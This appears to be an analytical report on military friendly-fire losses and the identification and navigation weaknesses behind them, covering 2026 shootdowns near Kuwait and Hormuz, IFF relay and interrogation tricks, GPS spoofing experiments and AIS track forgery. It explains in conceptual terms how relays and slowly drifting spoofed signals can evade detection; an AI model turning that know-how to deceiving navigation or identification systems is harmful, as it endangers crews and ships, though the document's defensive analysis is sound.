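Air & Space Forces Magazine's own sources believed that at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) presents the magazine's report alongside the Journal's. Their agreement lends the claim some support, but both quoted unnamed people, who may have known each other or read the same early report.

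A Kuwaiti fighter is still the most likely explanation, and it is compatible with Central Command's statement because fighters are part of a country's air defences. It is less certain that a single fighter shot down all three jets. If one did, the three losses probably came from one mistaken belief about the whole group, and anyone estimating how often identification fails should not count them as three independent errors.

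### The Iranian pilots' claim

On 17 June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who said their raid had caused the shootdown. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) summarises the interview. The men said they had flown two F-5s, an old American-made type, to bomb Camp Buehring, a US Army base in northern Kuwait, and had stayed below 50 feet and kept radio silence to avoid detection. They claimed they saw helicopters explode after they released their bombs, and that the raid so confused the Kuwaiti military that one of its fighters shot down the F-15s.

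Central Command's statement mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft months before the interview, which makes part of this more believable. But it did not specify the type of aircraft or where they attacked. The men in the interview hid their faces and wore no rank or unit badges, and the Iranian government had an obvious interest in presenting an American loss as the result of an Iranian success.

The timing is also uncertain. The pilots placed their raid on the second day of the war, but the shootdown in Kuwait happened on the morning of 2 March, the third calendar day. The two events could still have coincided if the pilots counted in 24-hour periods, but they could also have been many hours apart.

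Even if the raid took place as the pilots described, they could not have known why a Kuwaiti pilot fired. The Journal had published the story of the single F/A-18 in March, so their account does not independently confirm it. The drone attack described by the Journal's source could have alarmed the Kuwaitis even if no F-5s had attacked, and both attacks could have contributed. Only evidence from the Kuwaiti side, such as radar recordings or the pilot's testimony, could establish what caused the mistake.

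No such evidence appears to be public. In September 2026, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that data compiled by the Congressional Research Service listed the three F-15Es as destroyed by friendly fire. This confirms how officials classify the losses but does not explain them. By early December, neither Central Command nor Kuwait seems to have published investigation results.

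It is therefore unknown whether the F-15Es' transponders were working, whether the Kuwaiti pilot queried them, and whether the two air forces could see each other's positions. It is also unclear whether the pilot chose the targets or a controller on the ground assigned them. Each possibility would need a different remedy. For example, new codes would not help if the pilot never sent a query, and better pilot training would do little to prevent a controller's mistake.

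At least one of the F-15E pilots soon flew again. According to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026), a surface-to-air missile hit that pilot's jet over Iran about a month later.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected. Several news outlets reported that an uncrewed boat carried the pilot to safety (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

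The next day, Iran's armed forces said another American F-16 had shot the jet down by mistake, while the semi-official Mehr news agency gave a conflicting account (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). On 6 December, Central Command published a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft". Central Command and the Iranian armed forces therefore both held an American aircraft responsible, but Central Command did not say what type it was.

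Central Command added that the loss came after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched several drones and missiles towards merchant ships and American forces. The Red Sea and Kuwait shootdowns also came soon after drone or missile attacks. An American crew hunting drones could have mistaken the F-16 for a drone, but no official has said that this happened.

Abraham (2026) writes in *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* that "incorrect targeting" is also the Pentagon's new name for friendly fire in general. Unlike "friendly fire", which describes a result, the new term sounds like a cause, but it could cover quite different mistakes. A pilot might take a friend for an enemy, as the F-15 pilots did in 1994. Or the pilot might correctly identify an enemy drone and fire a missile that then follows a friendly jet. According to Hawley, a Patriot interceptor went astray in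 a similar way in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003. Better IFF might prevent the first mistake but would not necessarily prevent the second.

According to Abraham, an American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on a U.S. F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet before it went down, and Central Command's wording is consistent with the pilot having ejected to escape an approaching missile. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), however, describes the loss as confirmed friendly fire.

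Central Command says a full investigation is under way. It has not disclosed what weapon the other aircraft used, what its crew meant to hit, or whether IFF and Link 16 were working. No published finding has connected the loss of the F-16 or the F-15Es to the interference with satellite navigation during the war.

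## How enemies have exploited identification systems

Investigators of the 1994, 2003 and 2024 shootdowns blamed equipment faults, wrong or missing codes and human mistakes, and did not find that an enemy had interfered with identification friend or foe (IFF). But enemies have exploited IFF since the Second World War, mostly to find aircraft, because a transponder that answers a query also reveals its position. Posing as a friend is harder, and the best-known account of anyone doing it in combat is doubtful.

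### Making a transponder answer

Early transponders answered any query in the right format, whoever sent it. Ross Anderson's *Protocols*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes how the Germans exploited this. They queried the transponders of British and American bombers, which let them plot the aircraft at twice the normal radar range. The Allies discovered this in January 1944 from decoded German messages.

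The extra range comes from the reply weakening less with distance than a radar echo does. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the aircraft and its echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. A transponder sends a fresh signal, whose strength falls only with the square of the distance. Doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker but the reply only four times weaker.

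In late 1944 some of the Royal Air Force's Mosquito night fighters carried Perfectos, a device that sent out a pulse to trigger the Erstling, the identification friend or foe (IFF) set on German aircraft. The reply gave the Mosquito crew the German aircraft's direction, and the delay gave its distance. The reply also showed that the aircraft was almost certainly German, whereas a radar echo in the dark could have come from a British bomber.

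As German night-fighter losses rose, the Germans suspected the Erstling and ordered pilots to leave it off. How much Perfectos contributed to the losses is uncertain. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, judges that the British group flying these Mosquitoes "never really succeeded in getting to grips" with the German night fighters, partly because its crews had to hunt deep in enemy territory without help. Both accounts could be right, since an air force may change its procedures in response to losses that do not seriously weaken it.

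American forces used the same method over Vietnam. North Vietnamese MiG fighters carried transponders so that ground controllers could follow them. From May 1967, American radar aircraft carried equipment that could read these transponders, and Weapons and Warfare credits the equipment with helping in all four MiG kills that October. By 1972, a few F-4 fighters had their own system, nicknamed Combat Tree.

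According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, American crews had stopped firing missiles beyond visual range and gone back to identifying aircraft by eye, because they could not tell whether a target was a MiG or another American. Combat Tree helped because a reply from a North Vietnamese transponder was positive evidence of an enemy. Ordinary IFF could not provide this, since a missing American reply proved little. Crews still had to be certain that no friendly aircraft was in the way, because the reply did not rule out other aircraft close to the MiG.

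The North Vietnamese eventually found out about Combat Tree. TacAirNet's *How Combat Tree Made the F-4 Phantom II the Deadliest Fighter* (2017) reports that they told their pilots to switch on their transponders only when absolutely necessary. This exposed the pilots to their own side's surface-to-air missiles as well as to American fighters. The account describes a risk and is not evidence that a North Vietnamese missile hit a MiG with its transponder off.

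Perfectos and Combat Tree drew true answers from enemy transponders rather than forging a friendly identity. To prevent this, Mode 4 and Mode 5 transponders answer only queries that carry a valid code. In theory, Anderson writes, crews no longer need to switch their transponders off over enemy territory, but in practice an enemy who records a valid query can try sending it again. An enemy with a suitable receiver may also overhear the replies to genuine queries, because the transponder sends them in all directions.

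### Borrowing a friend's answer

Encryption is meant to stop an enemy from producing a valid reply. In a typical design, the interrogator sends an unpredictable number, the transponder encrypts it with a secret key, and the interrogator checks the result. An enemy without the key cannot encrypt the number, and replaying an old reply fails because the number changes each time. This protection fails if the enemy obtains any copy of the key. A working transponder captured with its key still loaded can give correct answers until the key changes.

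An enemy can also pass the number on to someone who has the key. Anderson compares this to the mathematician John Conway's point that anyone can get at least a draw against a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two grandmasters at once and relaying the moves between them.

Anderson's military example, which he calls "MIG-in-the-middle", came from an officer in the South African Air Force. In the late 1980s South Africa was fighting in southern Angola and northern Namibia. As the officer told it, several MiGs on the Angolan and Cuban side waited just north of the South African air defences until South African bombers attacked a target in Angola. The MiGs then flew openly into the defences, which sent them an IFF query. The MiGs relayed the query to Angolan air defence batteries, which transmitted it to one of the South African bombers. The bomber's transponder answered correctly, and the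 answer travelled back to the MiGs. They sent it to the South African defences as their own, and the defences let them through to bomb a camp in Namibia.

After Anderson published the story, a former officer in South Africa's communications security agency disputed it, saying that South African IFF did not yet use encryption during the war and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. Either point would undermine the story, because a bomber with its transponder off could not have answered, and the Cubans would have had little need to borrow an unencrypted answer that they could have imitated. The officer allowed that the raid may still have succeeded through some simpler trick. Anderson now presents the story as folklore that illustrates a real weakness. Others have told him that similar tricks mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East, but that is also hearsay.

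Relaying is better documented in car theft. Many modern cars unlock when they detect the owner's key nearby, and thieves have used a pair of radio relays to make a key inside a house appear to be beside the car. This works even if the key's encryption is perfect. Anderson reports that vehicle thefts in the United Kingdom rose by 56 percent in 2017, but that about half of the high-value thefts seem to have used a different method.

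A relay can be detected because it adds delay. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so the time before a reply limits how far away the sender can be. In Anderson's example, a correct reply within 20 milliseconds proves only that someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles. A shorter time limit reduces that distance. Suppose radar shows an aircraft 50 kilometres away, and its enemy crew relays the query to a real friend along a path 100 kilometres long. The query and reply each travel an extra 100 kilometres, so the reply arrives about two-thirds of a millisecond late, as if from an aircraft 150 kilometres away. The enemy can't shorten the path, and any delay in the relay equipment makes the mismatch larger.

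This check is weaker when the real friend is close to the enemy aircraft, because the extra distance may be too small to notice. Checking the direction of the reply helps less against this kind of relay, because the enemy aircraft transmits the borrowed reply itself, so it comes from the expected direction. Checking direction is more useful for preventing an operator from attributing a distant friend's reply to the wrong echo.

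Another safeguard is to include the aircraft's identity in the encrypted reply. Anderson describes a fighter that queries an enemy bomber, which relays the query to the fighter's wingman and returns the wingman's answer. If the answer contains the wingman's name, the fighter can detect the trick. A missile battery's crew might not be able to, because they may not know which friendly aircraft to expect.

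### What Mode 5 changes

Mode 5 ties its codes to the time of day as well as to a secret key, so a recorded query or reply soon expires. This protects well against recordings but less well against a live relay. In the example above, the borrowed reply arrives less than a thousandth of a second late, so a code valid for even one second would still work. Catching the relay also requires a precise check of distance. NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* quotes the US Navy's programme manager as saying that Mode 5 "reduces enemy disruption of IFF functions", but this is a general claim by the office responsible for the system and includes no measure of how well Mode 5 detects relays.

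Time-dependent codes also require synchronized clocks. If a friendly aircraft's clock drifts too far, the interrogator may reject its answer even though its key is correct, and the aircraft will look like one that did not answer.

The move to Mode 5 has been slow. The Navy's version entered full-rate production in 2012. A Pentagon test report, *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, gives 2014 as the target for a first usable capability across the US services and fiscal year 2020 for a full one. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, notes that each service ran its own development effort, as did some NATO countries. Around the 2020 deadline for replacing Mode 4, the defence journalist Withington expected NATO to keep using it for some time, and quoted a specialist who wanted all the older modes to remain operational during the transition. If a force still accepts replies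 in an older mode as proof that the sender is friendly, an enemy can attack that mode instead of Mode 5.

Front-line American forces were using Mode 5 by December 2024. Shukla (2026) writes in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* that everyone involved in the USS Gettysburg shootdown had both Mode 5 and Link 16. Neither the Pentagon nor NATO seems to publish a current count of the aircraft, ships and batteries with Mode 5, so it is hard to say how much of the alliance still depends on Mode 4.

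Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, also shows that having IFF equipment is not enough. In the five hours before the Gettysburg fired, its IFF failed and had to be reset five times, although the strike group's standing orders required fully working IFF. Better encryption would not have prevented these faults.

### How distrust leads to fratricide

A relay makes an enemy look friendly, so defenders initially fail to shoot it. It can lead to fratricide later if gunners who have let an enemy through stop believing friendly replies, because a working transponder then gives a friend much less protection. The enemy may not have to repeat the relay, since the gunners' suspicion could last long after the weakness is gone.

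During the Second World War, the danger that the enemy would locate aircraft by querying their transponders became so serious that some experts wanted to abandon IFF altogether, according to Anderson. They worried that one pilot in a formation of hundreds would ignore orders and leave a transponder on over enemy territory. Anderson points out that protection against one's own side may not be worth having if it makes it easier for the enemy to attack, since an enemy attack is more likely.

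After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States introduced infrared lights that marked friendly ground vehicles and were visible to anyone with night-vision goggles. Sastry (2024) notes in *Blue on Blue* that an adversary could exploit or imitate such simple markers.

Switching off IFF may be sensible for one crew but make the whole force less safe. Take the earlier example of 500 friendly and 500 hostile aircraft, with IFF failing for 2 percent of the friendly ones. If 40 percent of the friendly crews switch off, 200 aircraft are silent by choice and another six because of faults. Friendly aircraft then make up 206 of the 706 silent ones, or 29 percent, compared with 2 percent when no crew switched off. A battery that kept firing at every silent aircraft would endanger those 206, but if it stopped, it would need some other way to recognise the 500 hostile aircraft.

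Commanders can reduce this danger by telling gunners when and where friendly aircraft will be silent, and by giving those aircraft a holding area or a safe corridor of the kind recommended after the Patriot shootdowns.

### The Mi-17 at Budgam

On 27 February 2019, the Indian Air Force shot down one of its own Mi-17 helicopters at Budgam, near Srinagar in Kashmir. All six airmen aboard and a civilian on the ground died. India had bombed a target at Balakot in Pakistan the day before, and Pakistani jets were retaliating. The air battle was about 100 kilometres away, according to ThePrint's *Military Court orders dismissal of IAF officer for shooting down own chopper*, but bases across the region were on high alert.

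The helicopter had taken off from Srinagar air base with its IFF off. As the fighting grew, air traffic control called it back. At 10.10 a.m. the base's chief operations officer assigned an unidentified object, 23 kilometres away and approaching, to a missile unit. An Israeli-made Spyder missile hit the helicopter at 10.14. Thakur reported these times from the court-martial's findings in the Indian newspaper The Tribune. They are probably more reliable than the crash time of 10.05 given in the same paper during the inquiry by Banerjee's *Copter crash ‘self-hit’, IAF commander out*.

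According to Rediff (2019), the court of inquiry found that the helicopter's IFF was off, that staff had not followed standard procedures, and that the crew and the people on the ground had communicated and coordinated poorly. An Air Headquarters order dated 14 July 2017 required all aircraft flying north of 32 degrees latitude, which includes Srinagar, to keep their IFF on. Banerjee dates the requirement to 2018, after a near-collision between a fighter and a transport aircraft, and adds that the Srinagar base had issued contradictory orders. ThePrint's *IAF chief admits Mi17 crash was a ‘big mistake’* also says that the IFF was off, as was the practice at the base.

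These reports point to a local habit and conflicting orders as the reasons the helicopter was not transmitting an identification signal. They do not suggest that the crew was hiding from Pakistani aircraft, so Budgam is not a case of an enemy frightening a crew into not transmitting. The signal was missing before the battle appeared on the missile unit's screens, and the unit was ready to treat a missing signal as a threat. Nobody needed to jam the transponder or forge a signal.

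The rules for the alert made that silence especially dangerous. An official quoted in Defense Mirror's *IAF Mi-17 Chopper Downed by Friendly Fire During India-Pak Aerial Engagement* said that air defences were free to engage any aircraft that did not show itself to be friendly, either through IFF or by staying in airspace reserved for friendly aircraft. The helicopter did neither. Another official said controllers should have sent it to the reserved airspace to wait instead of back to the base. Either safeguard could have made up for the loss of the other, but the people at Srinagar had removed the IFF safeguard through local practice and the airspace safeguard by calling the helicopter back to base.

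ThePrint's sources said that if the helicopter's IFF had been on, the chief operations officer would have known it was Indian. That is probably true, provided that someone queried it and the reply reached the right screen. In 1994, the AWACS received IFF replies from the Black Hawks, but nobody acted on them.

The base had other evidence. Its own controllers had just told the helicopter to return, and it had been in the air for less than ten minutes. The national air defence network's control centre at Barnala had not marked it as hostile, although that did not prove it was a friend. ThePrint's sources said the base took it for a possible drone. Four minutes passed between the assignment and the hit, compared with the one minute the Patriot crew had in the Tornado case. That was probably long enough to ask the control tower which aircraft it had in the air. An AI agent with access to the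 tower's records could have checked the helicopter against them in seconds.

In April 2023 a court-martial found the chief operations officer guilty on five of nine charges, including letting the helicopter take off without IFF, failing to monitor its position and assigning it as a target, and ordered his dismissal. It acquitted the senior air traffic control officer on four charges and issued a severe reprimand on a fifth. Mohan's *Srinagar copter fratricide* reported that others, including two air commodores, had already faced administrative action. The head of the air force still had to confirm the dismissal. The Hindu reported that confirmation would have to wait for a ruling by the High Court of Punjab and Haryana, where the chief operations officer had challenged the proceedings.

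## False satellite navigation signals and the positions they produce

A correct IFF reply identifies a craft, but armed forces rely mostly on units' own satellite receivers to know where friendly units are. An enemy who can falsify the satellite signals can therefore make those units report false positions without breaking into the map, the radio network or the identification codes.

### How a receiver computes its position

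Each navigation satellite continuously broadcasts its own position and the time on its clock. A receiver notes when the signal arrives, and the delay multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite. An error of a millionth of a second adds 300 metres, and the receiver's own clock is usually less accurate than that. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite it has one equation:

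*m* = *r* + *c* × *b*

where *m* is the measured distance, *r* the true distance, *c* the speed of light and *b* the receiver's clock error. A position has three coordinates and *b* is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. With more than four it can also check whether all the measurements fit one position, and reject a satellite that disagrees with the rest.

Satellite navigation signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground, and a receiver finds them by searching for known patterns. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, explain that the patterns of civil signals are public and that nothing in them proves where the signals come from. A transmitter can therefore imitate a whole set of satellites, with arrival times that fit a false position. If the imitation is stronger than the real signals, the receiver may follow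 it instead.

The receiver's consistency check gives little protection, because the false signals all agree with each other. The check is meant to catch one faulty satellite, and as Bhatti and Humphreys put it, "fraud is different from faults". A backup receiver beside the first would compute the same wrong position, a common-cause failure. If the false position starts close to the true one and drifts away slowly, no sudden jump sets off an alarm.

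An enemy that can't imitate satellite signals can still rebroadcast real ones. Suppose an antenna on a hill receives the signals and a transmitter relays them to a truck in the valley. The relay delays every signal by the same amount, which has the same effect in the equations as an error in the receiver's clock. The truck's receiver therefore includes the delay in *b* and computes the position of the antenna on the hill.

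### The drone and yacht tests

In June 2012 a University of Texas at Austin laboratory led by Todd Humphreys tested false signals on a small drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys report that a signal sent from half a mile away made the drone's receiver show it rising straight up, so the drone flew down. Any vehicle that steers by its receiver will likewise move in the opposite direction to a false shift. Another account by the laboratory, *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* in Scientific American, puts the distance at about half a kilometre and the drone's price at $80,000.

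The test showed that someone at a distance could take control of a drone's height, but not that this would work against a military aircraft. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) describes the target as "an unprotected UAV in ideal conditions".

A year later the laboratory tried the same approach on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. The researchers brought their transmitter aboard and aimed it at the ship's GPS antennas. They made the ship's apparent position drift sideways, as if an ocean current were pushing it. The captain, Andrew Schofield, steered to keep the apparent position within 200 metres of the planned line, which took the real ship off the other side of the line and onto a parallel track about 700 metres away. Schofield said the people on the bridge were "absolutely unaware of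 any difference" and that no alarm sounded, according to Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with cheap GPS spoofers and laptops*.

The researchers later ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed, which compared the satellite position with dead reckoning, an estimate from the ship's compass and speed. During the first stage, when the drift was slow, the detector gave no warning before the ship was 200 metres off course. During a faster second stage, it warned in time in four of five runs, which differed only in when the checks took place. The researchers calculated that, under the experiment's conditions, the hardest attacks to detect had about a 90 percent chance of passing the 200-metre limit unnoticed. For a more typical voyage, they calculated that the risk fell almost to zero if the ship could tolerate an error of seven kilometres. Dead reckoning is therefore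 good at exposing large errors but often misses the small ones that matter when friendly troops are close to a target.

The yacht was an easier target than an enemy ship would be. The transmitter was a few metres from the antennas, the owner's crew had agreed to the test, and the ship's speed log was broken, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed. The result also applies less well on land, where a truck's movement over the ground can be measured from its wheels and no current could explain a drift in its reported position.

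### Iran's claim about the RQ-170

The best-known claim of spoofing in a real operation predates both tests. In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that the United States flew for the CIA. Shepard and colleagues note that it had only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iran had jammed the drone's control link, then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

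There are good technical reasons to doubt the engineer's account. A military drone would normally navigate by encrypted signals, which Iran could not have imitated without the key. For the account to be true, the drone must have switched to civil signals when Iran jammed the military ones, and no public evidence shows that it could. It presumably also carried inertial sensors, which measure movement without radio signals and whose readings would have conflicted with a sudden false position. Landing also requires an accurate height. The engineer attributed the damage to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two landing sites, but a drone that lost its link and came down on its own could have suffered the same damage.

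The 2012 test came after the capture and used a civilian drone, so it adds little support to Iran's account. Even the University of Texas at Austin's own announcement, *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV*, said the capture had underscored the fear of spoofing "but not proven" it. Iran's account is possible, but a jammed control link followed by an automatic descent would explain a nearly intact aircraft with fewer assumptions. There is no public proof of that explanation either.

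### Aircraft and ships in false places

Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed malicious attack of this kind when they wrote about the yacht. Airliners and large ships broadcast their positions openly, and these broadcasts now provide a great deal of evidence of interference.

*Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reproduces six countries' figures for the Baltic region. By their count, interference from Russian territory affected 23,438 flights in January 2025, 41,282 in April, and about 122,600 from January through April. The share of flights affected rose from around 7.5 percent in May 2024 to 27.4 percent in April 2025. The six countries are not neutral, but the UN's telecommunications agency also concluded that the source was in Russia. Russia has denied such charges, according to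 The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025).

These totals combine jamming and spoofing, so many of the flights may have lost their satellite position without receiving a false one. ICAO's paper counts spoofed flights separately only around Rostov, a Russian city near Ukraine. Between November 2024 and February 2025, 293 flights there reported more than 21,000 false positions along a circle around the city. Interference in northern Europe continued in late 2026. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Finnair flight had to break off its approach to Kuopio, Finland, and then landed on time from another direction.

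Large ships broadcast their identity and satellite position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a civilian counterpart to blue-force tracking. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) analysed AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and heading, and flagged reports that differed from the prediction by more than five kilometres, implied a speed above 60 knots or placed the ship on land. They then looked for areas where many unrelated ships had flagged reports at the same time, which excluded broken transmitters and crews who falsified their own reports.

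They found 31 such areas and judged that at least 22 showed strong evidence of spoofing. That count may be slightly too high, because two of the five areas in the Baltic and North Sea showed only irregular jumps, which the paper calls the hardest pattern to distinguish from ordinary faults. But the method misses shifts of less than five kilometres and episodes of less than half an hour, so it probably undercounts the ships affected.

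Spoofing was worst in the Black Sea. It affected 902 ships there, counting only those with at least 30 minutes of mostly impossible positions, or 2,297, counting every ship with at least one impossible position. Most of the ships were near Sevastopol, Sochi and Novorossiysk, which Russia controls, and comparatively few were near Odesa. Many appeared to sail in circles. Comparable figures for ground units in Ukraine do not seem to be public, since armies do not broadcast their positions.

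False positions can cause physical damage. In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea and stayed there for more than five weeks. Before the grounding, its AIS track jumped to a false straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found other ships' tracks on the same line in January, with latitudes identical to the fifth decimal place.

Spoofing in the Gulf was already persistent in the winter of 2024–25. Windward, a company that tracks ships, counted an average of 972 affected ships a day between 15 and 18 June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran. After the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Windward counted nearly 1,100 affected ships within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March. The company calls this jamming, but the ships appeared at false positions, some of them on land, which is a sign of spoofing.

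Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* gives much lower figures of 276 ships on the first day and 655 different ships over the first days of the war, probably partly because it counted only cargo-carrying ships. These ships had 1,735 episodes of interference, each typically lasting three to four hours. The problem has continued, and in November *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) put the number of ships affected at up to 1,000 a day.

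Iran may not be responsible for most of the interference. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Lloyd's List that the most likely source in the first days was neighbouring countries trying to stop Iranian strikes. False signals can send a cheap drone off course, but they affect every unprotected receiver in range. Raymaker and colleagues suspect a similar cause near Gaza, where ships' reported positions jumped to an airport in Jordan. AIS data cannot locate a transmitter, so both explanations are informed guesses. If they are right, a force that sends false signals to defend itself can also falsify its own side's positions.

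### What each defence protects against

An enemy cannot imitate encrypted military signals without the secret key that determines their pattern, but can still jam or rebroadcast them. A receiver with a good clock may notice the delay in a rebroadcast signal. The United States has been slowly introducing M-code, a newer military signal that is harder to jam. Neither the old signal nor M-code helps a receiver that has no current key, or one that switches to civil signals when an enemy blocks the military ones.

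Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered message authentication to civilian users since July 2025. A satellite sends data about its orbit and clock and a short code computed with a secret key, then transmits the key a little later so that the receiver can check that the code matches the data. A forger cannot compute the code while the key is secret, and a receiver with a roughly accurate clock will reject a message sent after the key has become public. This protects the content of the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure distance, so a genuine message that somebody has delayed and rebroadcast can still pass.

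False radio signals cannot directly affect inertial sensors, so these sensors can guide a vehicle through a jammed area and reveal a sudden false jump in its satellite position. But their errors grow with time. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*at*² after time *t*, so an error of 0.001 metres per second squared grows to 180 metres in ten minutes. A false satellite position that drifts slowly enough to stay within that error can go undetected. Many systems also use satellite positions to correct the inertial sensors, so a false position that the system accepts will gradually corrupt the inertial estimate too.

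Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while those from a single false transmitter arrive from one direction. A directional antenna with several elements can detect this difference and reduce its sensitivity in that direction, which also helps against jamming. Several transmitters in different places would be harder to detect. Bhatti and Humphreys thought a two-antenna version was especially promising for ships, where size and cost matter less than on handheld devices and small drones.

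Armed forces depend most on civilian receivers in handheld devices and small drones. Ukrainian units use large numbers of commercial drones and plan artillery fire on ordinary tablets. Some American and allied troops run map software on Android phones, which use civilian signals unless the soldier connects a military receiver. Contractors' trucks, chartered merchant ships and partner forces without access to American encryption keys often rely on civilian signals too. Armed forces do not seem to publish how many of their units use civilian receivers, but the number of these receivers supplying positions to a shared map will probably grow as more drones and phones report to it.

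### An authentic report of a false position

False signals near the Strait of Hormuz have put merchant ships in the wrong place on other ships' charts. A ship's receiver computes a false position, its AIS transponder broadcasts it, and nearby ships plot it. "It's just chaos on your electronic chart display," Humphreys said in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* describes displays that showed supertankers circling over dry land and container ships drifting through a nuclear power plant. Those positions are obviously false, but a shift of a few hundred metres in open water could easily go unnoticed.

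AIS is unencrypted, but encryption would not have helped. Suppose false signals shift an army vehicle's computed position two kilometres to the north. The receiver reports an accuracy of a few metres because the false signals are consistent with each other. The vehicle's radio encrypts and sends the report as usual, with the correct identity and the current time, and the map shows a friendly icon two kilometres from the vehicle. Unlike a stale report, which would carry an old time, this one shows no sign of error.

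The vehicle's crew might notice the error, but people can overlook even very large ones. Bhatti and Humphreys describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty lost its GPS signal in 1995 when an antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off course. The crew trusted the system because it had always been reliable, so they misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another and ran aground near Nantucket.

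A shifted position can also defeat the check that would have stopped the 2001 strike in Afghanistan, which compares a target with the nearest friendly unit. Suppose the crew of the same vehicle sees an enemy two kilometres to the south. Their computer adds that distance to the vehicle's false position and reports the vehicle's true position as the target. The check passes because the map shows the target two kilometres from the friendly icon. A spoken description, "two kilometres south of me", would also match the map. Such an exact coincidence would be rare, but any shift moves the icon and the reported target together, so comparing the two cannot reveal the shift.

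Evidence from outside satellite navigation, such as a known landmark, the direction of the vehicle's radio signal or a distance measured by radio from another unit, can reveal the error. A drone's view of the vehicle helps only if the false signals have not also shifted the drone's position. A server could also look for impossible movements by several units at once, as Raymaker and colleagues did with ships. Their five-kilometre threshold would miss a two-kilometre shift, but crude spoofing usually displaces some receivers much further than others. When a few icons in an area jump, the map should mark every satellite-derived position from that area as doubtful, including those that still look right.

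## False tracks in shared position feeds

False satellite signals corrupt a unit's position before the unit reports it. Someone can also falsify the report itself, or the feed that carries many reports to a shared map, even when every satellite receiver works correctly. In 2020 and 2021, somebody falsified data from AIS, the open system ships use to broadcast their positions, and made at least 15 warships appear where they were not.

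### Warships shown off Crimea

On 18 June 2021 the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen docked in Odesa, Ukraine. In the early hours of 19 June, the ship-tracking site MarineTraffic showed them approaching Sevastopol, the Russian naval base in occupied Crimea. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships still at the dock, roughly 300 kilometres away. According to TWZ's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*, the false tracks came within two nautical miles of the base.

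Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst for the environmental groups Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, connected these tracks to a much larger set. Bergman's article for Global Fishing Watch, *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, starts with a report in the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter that AIS had shown nine Swedish navy ships on manoeuvres in the Baltic on 4 and 5 February 2021. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked normal on a map. But AIS transmitters also exchange a lot of data besides names, positions and speeds, because they have to coordinate with each other, and Bergman found a pattern in this extra data that set the false tracks apart. The article does not describe the pattern, and a description would have helped forgers remove it.

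Bergman then searched a worldwide AIS database for the same pattern. Between 27 August 2020 and 15 July 2021, it appeared in the tracks of nearly 100 vessels, almost all of them American or European warships. To test whether the pattern indicated a false track, Bergman compared tracks with satellite images taken at the same time. Images covered the reported positions of 15 naval vessels from seven countries whose tracks had the pattern, and none showed a ship there. When the same vessels' tracks lacked the pattern, the images always showed a ship at the reported position.

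One of the 15 was the American survey ship Bruce C. Heezen. A radar image from 18 September 2020 shows two Norwegian trawlers, 35 and 27 metres long, but not the 100-metre Heezen, which AIS placed near them. The Heezen's false track entered the Baltic on 23 September, and four days later a broadcast that was probably real came from the coast of Virginia. In another case, AIS showed the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships off Ireland, but the satellite image shows none of them there.

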